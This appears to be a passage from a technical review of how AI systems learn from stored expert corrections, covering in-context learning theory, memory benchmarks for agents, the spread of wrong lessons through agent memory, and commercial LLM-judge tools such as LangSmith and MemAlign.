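Li and colleagues split the expected squared error into three parts. One is error that no linear rule could remove, and another is variance due to the limited number of examples. The remaining part is bias from mixing the rules. With standardised inputs and many examples, the bias is

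$$\left\lVert\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s - w_t\right\rVert^2,$$

which is the squared distance between the average rule and the current one. More examples per task reduce the variance but leave this bias in place. For $t$ unrelated rules of length 1, the bias works out at $1 - 1/t$. With five such rules it is 0.8, barely better than the error of 1 that a model would get by always answering zero.

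Old examples can also help. Take two rules of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$ to each other. Mixing them adds a bias of $(1-\cos\varphi)/2$ on the second task, but it halves the variance, which would otherwise be about $(d+1)/M$ for inputs with $d$ features. The formulas therefore imply that the old examples help when, roughly,

$$1 - \cos\varphi < \frac{d+1}{M}.$$

With 20 features and 100 examples of each rule, old examples help if the angle between the old and new rules is less than about 38°. With 1,000 examples of each, the limit falls to about 12°. Slightly outdated corrections are therefore worth keeping while new ones are scarce, but they do harm once the expert has made many new ones.

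### Forgetting with the old examples still in view

Prompt-based methods can lose earlier gains in practice, as in the test that moved from financial questions to biology. Li and colleagues show how a form of forgetting can arise even when all the old examples are still in the prompt. They ask the model a question from task $t$ right after that task, and again after all $T$ tasks. Forgetting is the expected squared difference between the two answers:

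$$F_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Y}_t - \hat{y}_t)^2\big].$$

By the end of the prompt, the average includes the later rules as well, and the share of each early rule has fallen from $1/t$ to about $1/T$. With standardised inputs and many examples, the definition simplifies to

$$F_t \approx \left\lVert\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}w_s - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s\right\rVert^2.$$

If examples with slope +1 come first and an equal number with slope −1 follow, the estimate moves from +1 to 0 and the forgetting is 1.

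This definition counts any change in the answer as forgetting, even when a wrong answer becomes right. The order of the tasks also has a limited effect. The final average weights all tasks equally, so the final answers are the same in any order. Order changes only the earlier answers they are compared with. The theory therefore cannot explain why the models that Kossen and colleagues tested leaned towards the more recent rule.

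Li and colleagues also write that forgetting gets worse when later tasks resemble the earlier one, but their formula implies the opposite. In the simplified case of two rules of length 1, forgetting of the first is 0 if the second is identical, 0.5 if it is unrelated and 1 if it is the reverse. This result is more intuitive for a correction loop, since a new correction that agrees with an old one should not cause the old one to be forgotten.

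### Tests of the theory

Li and colleagues trained transformers with about 0.2 million and 9.5 million weights on regression problems, then gave them prompts with five tasks. On the first task, error fell steadily as the number of examples grew. On later tasks, it rose until there were about three examples per task, then fell. Error was also higher when the tasks' rules were less alike, and both results fit the theory.

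The results for sparse regression, where most features are irrelevant, are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues scale the errors so that the lowest in the test is 0 and the highest is 1. On the fifth task, the error rose from 0.33 with seven examples per task to 0.85 with nine, which they attribute to interference. But the error jumps in the same way on the other tasks, and the jump depends on the length of the prompt. Counting examples and questions together, the error is at most 0.42 when the question is at position 40 or earlier, and at least 0.71 from position 42 on. The models may have failed because these prompts were longer than those in their training.

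A test on data generated by small neural networks has no such jump and is better evidence. As the number of examples per task rose from 1 to 19, error on the first task fell from 0.53 to 0, while error on the fifth task rose from 0.72 to 1.

The last experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The prompt contained film reviews labelled by sentiment, followed by news items labelled by topic. These are the accuracies:

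| Examples per task | News, no reviews in prompt | News, after reviews | Reviews, no news in prompt | Reviews, after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 58.0% | 93.4% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 63.0% | 93.8% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 67.0% | 94.8% | 49.6% |
| 19 | 66.8% | 68.4% | 92.2% | 53.6% |

With 19 examples per task, the film reviews no longer lowered accuracy on news. The model must have given the reviews less weight when it labelled news, because more examples do not reduce the bias of a learner that averages everything.

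Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50% once the news items came in between, which is no better than guessing between two labels. Li and colleagues scored the answers by searching the model's text for keywords, and they do not break down the errors. The model may have confused positive with negative, or it may have answered with a news topic. A program that only accepts valid labels could prevent the second kind of error. The two tasks also use different labels, whereas old and new corrections in a loop often disagree about the same labels.

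### Dates, stated changes and retrieval

Transformers can do better than average all their examples. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied a rule that switches once, at an unknown point. The best predictor considers every possible time $k$ for the switch:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, m_k(t).$$

Here $m_k$ is the prediction based only on examples after $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the probability that the switch happened at $k$, given the data. Dudley and colleagues proved that some transformer can approximate this predictor as closely as desired. It needs more attention heads (parallel attention units) when there are more candidate switch times, but only a fixed number if the exact time is given.

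They then trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples and tested them with a switch after the twelfth. When a model had no information about the timing, its error rose to nearly ten times its starting level and took several examples to recover. A model given the timing in advance showed no spike. A model given the timing just after the switch made one very bad prediction and then did as well as the model given it in advance.

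In one test, the new rule was almost the reverse of the old one, as in the example with slopes of +1 and −1. The transformer with information about the timing used the old examples with their sign reversed. For a learner like this, the forty old corrections would again be useful evidence.

Timing information also helped on real data. Dudley and colleagues used a pretrained tabular model to forecast infectious diseases in Thailand, and added the time to or since a policy change as an input. This reduced the error of forecasts made shortly before the change by about 25%, without retraining. The proof covers only a single switch between linear rules and does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the right weights.

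A correction loop can supply the same kind of information in words. The system can date each correction, and the expert can state a change outright: "From 1 March, refunds go to Account." For a model that follows the statement, this one sentence has the same effect as the 41 new corrections that the Bayesian learner needed. Retrieval can then leave out corrections that the new rule replaces and keep rare ones regardless of age. In principle this resolves the dilemma, because the system no longer has to discard corrections by age.

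Someone has to notice the change, and with criteria drift the expert's standard may shift too gradually for anyone to date it. A statement of the change may also lose its effect as examples accumulate, as happened in the flipped-label tests by Kossen and colleagues, so it is safer to remove the outdated corrections as well.

Even one leftover correction can make a small model less accurate. Jiao and colleagues changed one example in the prompt to follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and the damage persisted when seven of the eight examples were right. An averaging learner would give the stray example one eighth of the weight, and the Bayesian learner with 90% reliable labels would favour the majority by $9^6$ (more than 500,000) to one. Yet on the arithmetic task, 81% of the answers that Qwen3-4B changed from right to wrong followed the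 stray example. The effect also depended on the example's position in the prompt. The largest of these models had 8 billion weights, so current leading models may be less affected by an expert's occasional mistake.

None of these theories includes the expert's reasons, or a model that works through a conflict before it answers. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys agents that adapt to change through their context. It says that theory does not yet explain how performance depends on context length, memory size or retrieval errors, which are the main design choices in a correction loop.

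The assumption that all cases look alike is also unrealistic for support tickets. A refund request and a forgotten password have little in common, so a model can usually tell which corrections apply to which ticket. Li and colleagues' theory therefore probably overstates how much corrections about different kinds of case interfere with each other. It should be most accurate when the right answer for one kind of case has changed and nothing in the prompt indicates when it changed.

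## Trials of agents that store corrections and look them up

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search function or a database, to work through a task in several steps. A correction may concern one wrong action in a long conversation, and the agent has to find that correction in a later conversation that begins differently. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this in a simulated bank. One model passed 2.6 times as many attempts with stored corrections as without them. But there is little sign that a correction helped with any task except the one it came from.

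### A simulated bank

The test uses the banking part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents. A second language model, GPT-5.2, plays the customer from a script the agent can't see. The agent can read and change the bank's database, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state. It receives no rules in advance and has to search about 700 policy documents for them. The best published agents pass about 25% of attempts, and only about 40% when the prompt contains the documents they need.

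Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times, under one of three conditions:

- With no memory, it could only search the policy documents.
- With verdicts, it also learned after each conversation whether it had passed.
- With corrections, it received the verdict and, after a failure, the full list of right actions.

The agents with memory started with an empty store. All 97 tasks were attempted once before any was repeated, so the four attempts at each task were far apart.

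Each conversation ends with a writing step. The agent sees the feedback and writes one distilled rule, which has to say when it applies and what to do. Here is an invented example:

```
VERIFIED RULE: travel card without an annual fee
WHEN the customer wants a travel card and refuses every card with an annual fee
THEN call apply_for_credit_card with card_name="Voyager Basic"
     and customer_name=<their name>
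```

After a failure in the corrections condition, the agent also sees how its actions differed from the right ones. The software blocks the resulting rule from being saved if the rule omits a decisive value, such as a product name or an amount. In the verdicts condition, the agent isn't told what it should have done, so after a failure it may only record what to avoid. If two situations look alike but need different actions, the agent can merge their rules into one with two branches. It cannot save anything during a conversation, which keeps confident mistakes out of the store.

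In the reading step, the agent has to search the store itself. The customer's first message comes with a reminder to search before responding and to reread any verified rule before changing an account.

### Results at the bank

| Model and condition | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once (of 97) | Chance that a pass is followed by another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
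| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

For Mistral Large, the advantage of corrections over no memory is 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 15.7. It appears only after the first attempt, as it should if it comes from the store:

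| Mistral Large, tasks passed | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Verdicts | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Corrections | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections went from 26 passes on the first attempt to 48 on the fourth.

Tablan and colleagues emphasise that, with corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory. This number is somewhat inflated, because the model solved eight of the other 13 tasks only once in four attempts without memory, so a second run without memory would probably have solved some of the 84 as well. Three of the 22 passed on the first attempt, before the agent had received any correction on them. Thirteen of the 22 passed only once, and just four failed at first and then passed three times in a row. Comparing all 97 tasks avoids the bias of selecting only those the model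 had failed without memory, and the result still clearly favours corrections.

In the last column of the first table, Mistral Large's retention is higher with verdicts (88%) than with corrections (65%), but this is weak evidence that verdicts produce more lasting lessons. The 88% comes from only 26 passes, 23 of which were followed by another pass, and most were on tasks the model could sometimes do anyway. With corrections, it passed much harder tasks, but not reliably afterward. Its 65% is hardly better than the 61% without memory, which only reflects that some tasks are easier than others. For Claude Sonnet 5, corrections did improve retention, from 70% to 83%.

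Memory can also do harm. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) recommends counting gains and losses separately, because overall accuracy hides the losses. Claude Sonnet 5 had solved 40 tasks without memory. With corrections, it solved 28 more but failed 6 of the original 40. Some of these losses are probably due to chance. The model solved one task in three of four runs without memory, in no runs with its own rules, and in every run with rules written by Mistral Large.

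### Learning or answer caching?

The agents attempted the same 97 tasks four times, and the rules contain the right actions word for word, so the store may have worked as an answer key. Tablan and colleagues reply that a rule describes a situation, and that the customer's hidden script never enters the store. The simulated customer also phrases things differently each time, so the agent has to recognise that a rule applies. These are good reasons to doubt that the system merely matches text, but the right answer to each task never changes, and recognising a repeated task is much easier than handling a new one.

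The stores also worked for a different model. When Mistral Large used the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, it passed 28.9% of attempts, more than the 23.7% it reached on its fourth attempt with its own store. Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's store. An organisation that changes models could therefore keep its corrections, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. The transfer is weak evidence against caching, though, because the second model faced the same 97 tasks and an answer key would have helped it too. The results for individual tasks suggest that the store did work as an answer key. With Claude Sonnet 5's store, Mistral Large solved nine tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 had never solved in its run with corrections. The useful content of those rules probably came from the corrections, not from the stronger model's own work.

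A third argument is that rules sometimes misled the agent on similar-looking tasks, whereas a cached answer would affect only tasks it matches. But a cache that searches by similarity can also return the wrong answer.

The first attempts are the strongest evidence against broad generalisation. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from almost all the other tasks. If those lessons had helped with new tasks, agents with memory would have done clearly better on first attempts. Mistral Large passed 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 passed 26 with corrections and 22 without memory. Tablan and colleagues treat both pairs as roughly equal. They suggest that each task depends on its own decisive rule, which left little to carry over. They may well be right, though they acknowledge that the design does not measure generalisation to new kinds of task.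 The result is still useful to a business whose customers keep making the same requests.

The study has other weaknesses. Its feedback was always right. Each correction was a complete list of actions, which is more than a busy expert would write. Each condition ran only once, so the intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not the variation between runs. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system, but they have released the test software and data.

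### Knowledge that only insiders have

An experimenter can measure generalisation by collecting corrections on some cases and testing on others. Cook and colleagues did this by randomly splitting questions about 11 databases into two halves. For each question in the first half, a simulated expert commented on the agent's queries until the agent got the query right or the conversation reached 25 steps. The expert worked from the correct query and human annotators' notes on what the data mean.

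These notes stand in for tacit knowledge, which people in an organisation share but rarely write down. In one example from the agent's instructions, the correction to a question about free school meals is that the figures are in the table "frpm", not "schools". Even a model with perfect command of the query language has no way to infer this.

For the agent that decided step by step what to look up, about two fifths of the gain on corrected questions carried over to new ones. The contributions of the different kinds of memory were very uneven:

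| What the agent could look up | Corrected questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9% | 32.4% |
| Past questions with their correct queries | 76.9% | 49.4% |
| The same, plus distilled lessons | 79.1% | 50.8% |
| The same, plus solutions to parts of questions | 81.3% | 49.5% |
| The same, plus facts about the database | 81.7% | 51.3% |

Most of the benefit came from plain examples of right answers. The three kinds of distilled knowledge together added under two points on new questions, averaged over three runs. The lessons lowered the accuracy of the simpler agent with a fixed prompt template from 77.4% to 64.5%, even on questions it had already answered correctly with the expert's help. This agent could not choose what to search for and had to write the query in a single attempt.

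Examples and lessons also fixed different errors. Agents with the lessons were better at combining tables but worse at details such as filters than agents without them. In most cases the simpler agent improved faster over the first 10 to 20 questions, but the step-by-step agent later overtook it.

Cook and colleagues also measured the share of new questions that needed an expert note closely matching one behind a stored question. The step-by-step agent's accuracy tended to be higher when this share was higher. Corrections probably carried over here and not at the bank because many questions about one database depend on the same fact, whereas each bank task seems to depend on its own rule. An expert can estimate the value of a correction by asking how many future cases will need the same knowledge.

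### How much comes from experience?

*Continual Learning Exam* tests longer professional work, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. In one task, the agent works for a chip company that uses an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent first lists what has changed in newer versions, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes notices for customers. The knowledge to carry forward includes procedures, earlier results and a colleague's preferences.

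The benchmark covers eleven models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its notes and skills. These are some of the results from October 2026:

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one attempt | Levels passed, feedback and a second attempt | Tasks finished with feedback (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 28 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 23 |
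| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 21 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 19 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 7 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 4 |

The feedback gives only the broad category in which the work fell short, not the right answer, so it is much weaker than an expert's correction. The median gain of 5.3 points is therefore a poor estimate of how much expert corrections could help.

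With the same six models and feedback, the Hermes-Agent harness passed 28.2% of levels on average, and the OpenClaw harness passed 16.8%. Better memory may not explain the gap, because the harnesses differ in more than how they store experience.

None of these figures isolates the benefit of experience. Agents that passed the fourth level often passed the fifth too, for instance, but only the strongest attempts got that far. To isolate it, one would run the same agent with its notes and skills wiped before each task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends this comparison:

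$$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{kept}}(t) - P_{\text{reset}}(t).$$

Here $P_{\text{kept}}(t)$ is performance on task $t$ with the accumulated memory, and $P_{\text{reset}}(t)$ is performance without it. *Continual Learning Exam* describes such a test but doesn't report results from one.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did run it. Their six tasks include forecasting disease outbreaks and querying a database with obscure table names, and each has a hidden structure that an agent can learn only from experience. They divide the gain from memory by the room for improvement:

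$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{kept}} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

The simplest design, keeping the entire history in the prompt, did best, with a gain of 25.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it edited itself. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. The task sequences are short (the database task, for example, has 40 questions), so the simplest design may not stay ahead over months of work.

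Halfway through the database task, some tables change their names and formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept relying on early mistaken conclusions even after feedback contradicted them. The agents also relied too much on the latest cases and neglected older ones that were still relevant. Both problems resemble the conflict between old and new corrections in the theory of in-context learning, but they occurred in much stronger models than the small transformers used in that theory.

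### How a wrong lesson spreads

In the bank and the database study, the agents learned from feedback that was reliably right. A working system will also store mistakes, and these can spread. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini: one that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. They found that the more closely a stored case resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's answer tended to resemble the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right. The agent's answer then entered the store, and the agent could retrieve it for a later case.

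A simple model shows how much damage this can do. Suppose an agent retrieves one recent answer for each new case. It errs with probability $r$ if that answer is right and $w$ if it is wrong. If a share $e$ of recent answers is wrong, the next error rate is

$$e' = (1-e)\,r + e\,w, \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad e^{*} = \frac{r}{1 - w + r}.$$

With $r = 20\%$ and $w = 90\%$, the error rate starts at 20%, rises to 34% and then 44%, and settles at 67%. A reviewer would keep it at 20% by removing every wrong answer, or hold it to about 35% by removing only half of them.

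To measure the effect in a real agent, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent in two versions that retrieved the same cases. In one version, they replaced the agent's stored answers with the right ones. When the agent stored everything, it did worse than with the right answers, and the gap widened over time. When it stored only good answers, the gap closed. They then compared several ways of deciding what to store and what to delete:

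| What the agent kept | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Answers that passed a check against the truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

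Agents that stored every answer did worse than agents that learned nothing. Checking answers against the truth, which simulates a human reviewer, gave the best results on all three tasks. Like the thumbs up in StreamBench, this check is used only to choose which answers to keep, so it uses less of the expert's knowledge than a correction would.

The agents delete a stored case once they have retrieved it several times and the resulting answers were poor on average. When a reliable check judged the answers, deletion improved all three agents. Some cases apparently look relevant but help little, even when their own answers are right. When a language model judged the answers instead, deletion made two of the three agents worse, because the model misjudged answers and good examples were removed. The network agent scored well below what it had scored with only the starting examples.

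Many stored cases were unnecessary. When Xiong and colleagues also removed cases that the hospital agent rarely retrieved, its store shrank from 1,012 cases to 248, and accuracy was 42.9%. In a correction loop, though, removing rarely retrieved cases can delete the only correction for a rare fault, as eviction by age can.

### When deleting the rule is not enough

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes another way distilled rules can spread errors, in which a wrong rule comes back after someone deletes it. While the rule is in use, it influences the agent's actions, which the system records. When the agent later distils new rules from that record, it may arrive at the same mistake. If an expert had wrongly told the ticket sorter that all crashes go to Technical, the store would contain many crash tickets in that queue, and a model looking for patterns in them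 could easily write the rule again.

Their direct evidence for this is limited. In most of six settings, rules distilled from records made under a seemingly harmful rule were more often harmful themselves. But a rule was classed as harmful only because attempts using it succeeded less often, and agents may have looked up some rules mainly for hard tasks. Wang and colleagues say this comparison cannot establish a causal effect.

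The immediate effect of rules is clearer. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. The drop with wrong rules is about one task, so this small test is better evidence that correct rules help than that wrong ones hurt.

Their remedy is to store only records of what happened and write fresh guidance for each task, which the agent discards afterwards. They tested it with three models in three simulated environments: household chores, online shopping and school science. After ten rounds of learning, the average success rates were:

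| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records only, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

In four direct comparisons, agents scored 3 to 28 points higher without the guidance than with it. These agents wrote their rules from their own successes and failures, without an expert, so the result does not show that a person's verified rule is harmful. It agrees with Cook and colleagues, whose agents also got most of their benefit from plain records of past cases.

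Checking rules before storing them had mixed effects. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule for the shopping task, success with stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to the system that used temporary guidance lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Repeatedly rewriting the memory is another risk. *Always-On Agents* describes a study in which a model kept consolidating its written memory. The memory helped at first, but eventually the agent did worse than with no memory. The harm grew with the amount of rewriting and did not come from any single bad entry. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares a memory built from all the experience at once with one built from the same experience in batches, so any difference between them must come from how the memory was updated.

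The bank's memory system guards against such decay by instructing the agent never to contradict or weaken a verified rule, but this could also protect a rule that has gone out of date. If the bank changed its policy on travel cards, the agent would fail and receive a new correction, but its instructions would still forbid it to overturn the old rule. It could write a note about the conflict, or merge the two rules into one with a branch for each, but neither would remove the old action from the store. Tablan and colleagues did not test a change of policy, so it is unclear whether their system's automatic clean-up would resolve the conflict.

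## Correction loops in deployed evaluation tools

Correction loops have reached commercial software mainly through judge models, language models that grade the outputs of other systems. A company might use one to check thousands of chatbot replies a day for accuracy or tone. These qualities are hard to test with ordinary code, and experts don't have time to read every reply.

Correction loops are practical for LLM judges because teams often have experts check a sample of the grades anyway. An expert who changes a "pass" to a "fail" produces a labelled example in a few seconds, whereas correcting a long report would mean rewriting it. Grading standards are also hard to put into instructions, and grades have a particular format. Chase (2024), in *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences*, says examples work especially well under these conditions.

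### From a changed score to an example in the prompt

Chase's post introduced a correction loop in LangSmith, a platform for testing and monitoring applications built on language models. Its maker, LangChain, explains the first step in LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores*. A reviewer opens a grade, clicks an edit icon and types the right score, with an explanation if they like. LangSmith saves the correction in a dataset, and a minute or two later it can appear in the judge's prompts. For a judge that grades replies to support tickets, an entry might look like this invented one:

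```
Ticket: I forgot my password.
Draft reply: Passwords must have at least 12 characters.
Explanation: True, but it does not tell the customer how to reset the password.
Helpfulness (0 to 1): 0
```

According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, each prompt contains five stored examples by default, and LangSmith chooses them at random if more than five are stored. With 200 corrections in the dataset, each appears in one prompt out of 40 on average. An expert who corrects an unusual case therefore can't count on that correction being in the judge's prompt when a similar case comes up. Choosing examples by similarity would help, as it did in MemPrompt.

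The entry contains the corrected score but not the judge's original one, so it avoids the kind of prompt that misled models in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's tests.

Chase gives no measurements of how much the judges improve. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* describes a later feature that lets teams measure this by testing each version of a judge's prompt against examples that people have graded. Another tool, Langfuse (2026), stores an expert's corrected output beside the original and can export the pairs for fine-tuning, so those corrections may end up in a model's weights.

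### Rules and cases in MemAlign

Databricks, a company that sells data and AI software, has published many more measurements. Its *MemAlign* describes a method that combines distilled rules with retrieved cases. In one example, a judge approves a database query because it is correct and efficient, but an expert rejects it because it reads raw tables instead of the company's certified version of the data. A model distils the expert's explanation into the rule "Always prefer certified views over raw tables." The system can also store the case. The prompt for each new grade then contains all the rules and, by default, the five most relevant cases.

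Databricks compared MemAlign with prompt optimisers, which search for better instructions by testing them on labelled examples. The judges learned from up to 50 examples per dataset and were tested on the rest. The datasets covered answer correctness, faithfulness to a source, safety, choices between two answers, and detailed criteria such as the use of humour. Most tests used GPT-4.1-mini, with three runs each.

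| | MemAlign | Prompt optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of adapting a judge | $0.03 | $1 to $5 |
| Time to adapt it | About 40 seconds | 9 to 85 minutes |
| Accuracy on examples it learned from | Often above 90% | Often 70% to 89% |
| Accuracy on new examples | Higher on answer correctness | About equal on the other four |
| Extra time per grade | Up to 0.8 to 1 second | None |

The cost and time are averages over ten datasets from one benchmark. They make it practical for an expert to correct a grade, update the judge and see the result immediately. The extra time per grade partly offsets this benefit. If each grade takes one second longer and grades run one after another, the time saved on adapting the judge is used up after roughly 500 to 5,000 grades.

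The high accuracy on seen examples is unsurprising, because the store can return the same example with the expert's grade attached. It does mean that corrected mistakes mostly stay corrected, which Databricks emphasises and which the prompt optimisers often failed to achieve. On new examples, MemAlign was only about as accurate as the optimisers in four of the five categories, so its main advantages are speed and cost.

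Databricks also tested whether experts should write explanations or just give labels. Explanations had a slight advantage with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed with more examples. This supports asking for reasons when an expert has time for only a few cases. But the test covered only one criterion, whether a model correctly interprets technical terms, and explanations might help more with a rule that is harder to guess from labels.

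MemAlign is now the default method in Databricks' guide *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, which recommends at least 10 corrected cases and preferably 50 to 100. Databricks also promises 30% to 50% better agreement with people. That figure is not evidence for MemAlign, because Databricks made the same promise in *Align judges with humans*, an earlier version of the guide, written when the default was a prompt optimiser called SIMBA.

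### Grading notebooks and answering database questions

A follow-up by the same company tested MemAlign on a harder grading task. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, had experts grade 50 notebooks, which are documents that combine code and text. Databricks' coding assistant had written them to solve machine-learning problems. Nine judges each graded one aspect on a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers split the notebooks into four groups and tested the judges on each group after they had learned from the other three. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's:

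| Aspect | Error before | Error with rules and cases | Error with rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Use of the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | Down by 0.294, not significant |
| Handling of missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | No improvement |
| Logging of experiments | 0.062 | No significant change | 0.396 |

Only the first three aspects in the table improved significantly, and all three were among the four with the largest initial errors. The error on the remaining one, data exploration, rose by 0.13, though this may be chance. Experts disagreed with each other most on that aspect, so their corrections gave the judge no consistent standard to learn.

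Without the stored cases, results were worse on almost every aspect, which fits what Cook and colleagues found about plain examples. Nosov and colleagues had expected the cases to confuse the judge, because the most similar of only 50 notebooks might not be very similar.

These notebooks were new to the judges, so the result is better evidence of generalisation than the accuracy on seen examples. But the test was small. Not every aspect applies to every notebook, and the published averages for missing data are possible only if that aspect applied to 19 or 38 notebooks. If it applied to 19, the total error fell from nine points to one. The confidence intervals may also be about 30% too narrow, because Nosov and colleagues appear to have calculated them by drawing samples of 100 from only 50 notebooks. The judges were initially too generous, so an instruction to grade more strictly might have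 removed part of the error, but the post includes no such comparison.

Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* applies MemAlign to an assistant that answers business questions by querying a database, so the memory improves the answers themselves. With labelled examples from ten sets of business data, the score on new questions rose from near zero to 70%, about five points higher than an assistant with expert-written instructions. The average number of steps per question fell from about 20 to 5, because the assistant no longer had to explore the database each time.

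Another test used old user conversations without reference answers. A judge model selected the helpful ones, and the assistant stored them. Its score rose from 2.5% to over 50%, passing the 33% achieved with expert-written instructions after only 62 records. The low starting scores suggest that the assistant knew almost nothing about the data. In that case, learning which table holds the revenue figures can fix a large share of the errors at once. The test also doesn't measure the effect of expert correction, since no expert reviewed the conversations.

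Databricks ran all of these tests itself, on a product it sells. The conversations came from real use, but they were fed to the assistant afterwards, and it was scored on benchmark questions. Databricks did not measure whether the assistant improved while people were using it.

Databricks has seen less encouraging results in operation, though it gives no figures. Agents cited incorrect notebooks from earlier runs and reused the results with more confidence than before. Xiong and colleagues measured this spread of wrong lessons in experiments. Databricks also warns that agents may keep querying tables that have since been renamed or deleted, and may never search for a memory they don't expect to exist. Nosov and colleagues, however, report that the corrected judges helped them find and fix weaknesses in the coding assistant.

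### Tests by researchers who don't sell the tools

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, built a judge for ChatInvent, an assistant that chemists at AstraZeneca use to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts graded its answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant stayed within its role. Twenty of the questions were available as examples for the judge's prompt, and ten served as the test. Each grade $h$ from the experts' majority vote and each grade $p$ from the judge is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the alignment over $N$ questions and $M$ criteria is

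$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(1 - |h_{ij} - p_{ij}|\big).$$

Adding examples raised the alignment of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten questions graded on four criteria give only 40 grades, so moving one grade half a step closer to the experts' adds 0.0125. The whole gain equals five such half-steps.

Chance could easily produce a change of this size. If five grades moved half a step closer and none moved away, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If seven moved closer and two moved away, the gain would be the same, but the chance of such a split would be 18%. Grades for the same answer also tend to rise and fall together, which weakens the evidence further. A test on ten questions would reveal a collapse like the one Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found, but it can't establish a gain of 0.06.

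Another reason for caution is that the 30 questions came from 20 templates, so some test questions may have been variations on those in the prompt. The judge also received its examples only once, so this was not a repeated loop. Perfect agreement may be out of reach, because experts who saw five of the questions twice gave the same grade only 82% of the time on average.

A much larger study gives little reason to expect big gains on subjective criteria. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared 42 judges with human ratings of answers in Indian languages. Some of the judges were versions of three open models with human-rated examples in the prompt. On health advice, the examples raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.081 to 0.122. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in human scores that the judge accounts for, which rose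 from 0.7% to 1.5%. The low values may partly reflect noisy human ratings, since the benchmark pooled 15 raters and doesn't record who gave which score. The examples were also ratings from a dataset rather than corrections of the judge's own mistakes.

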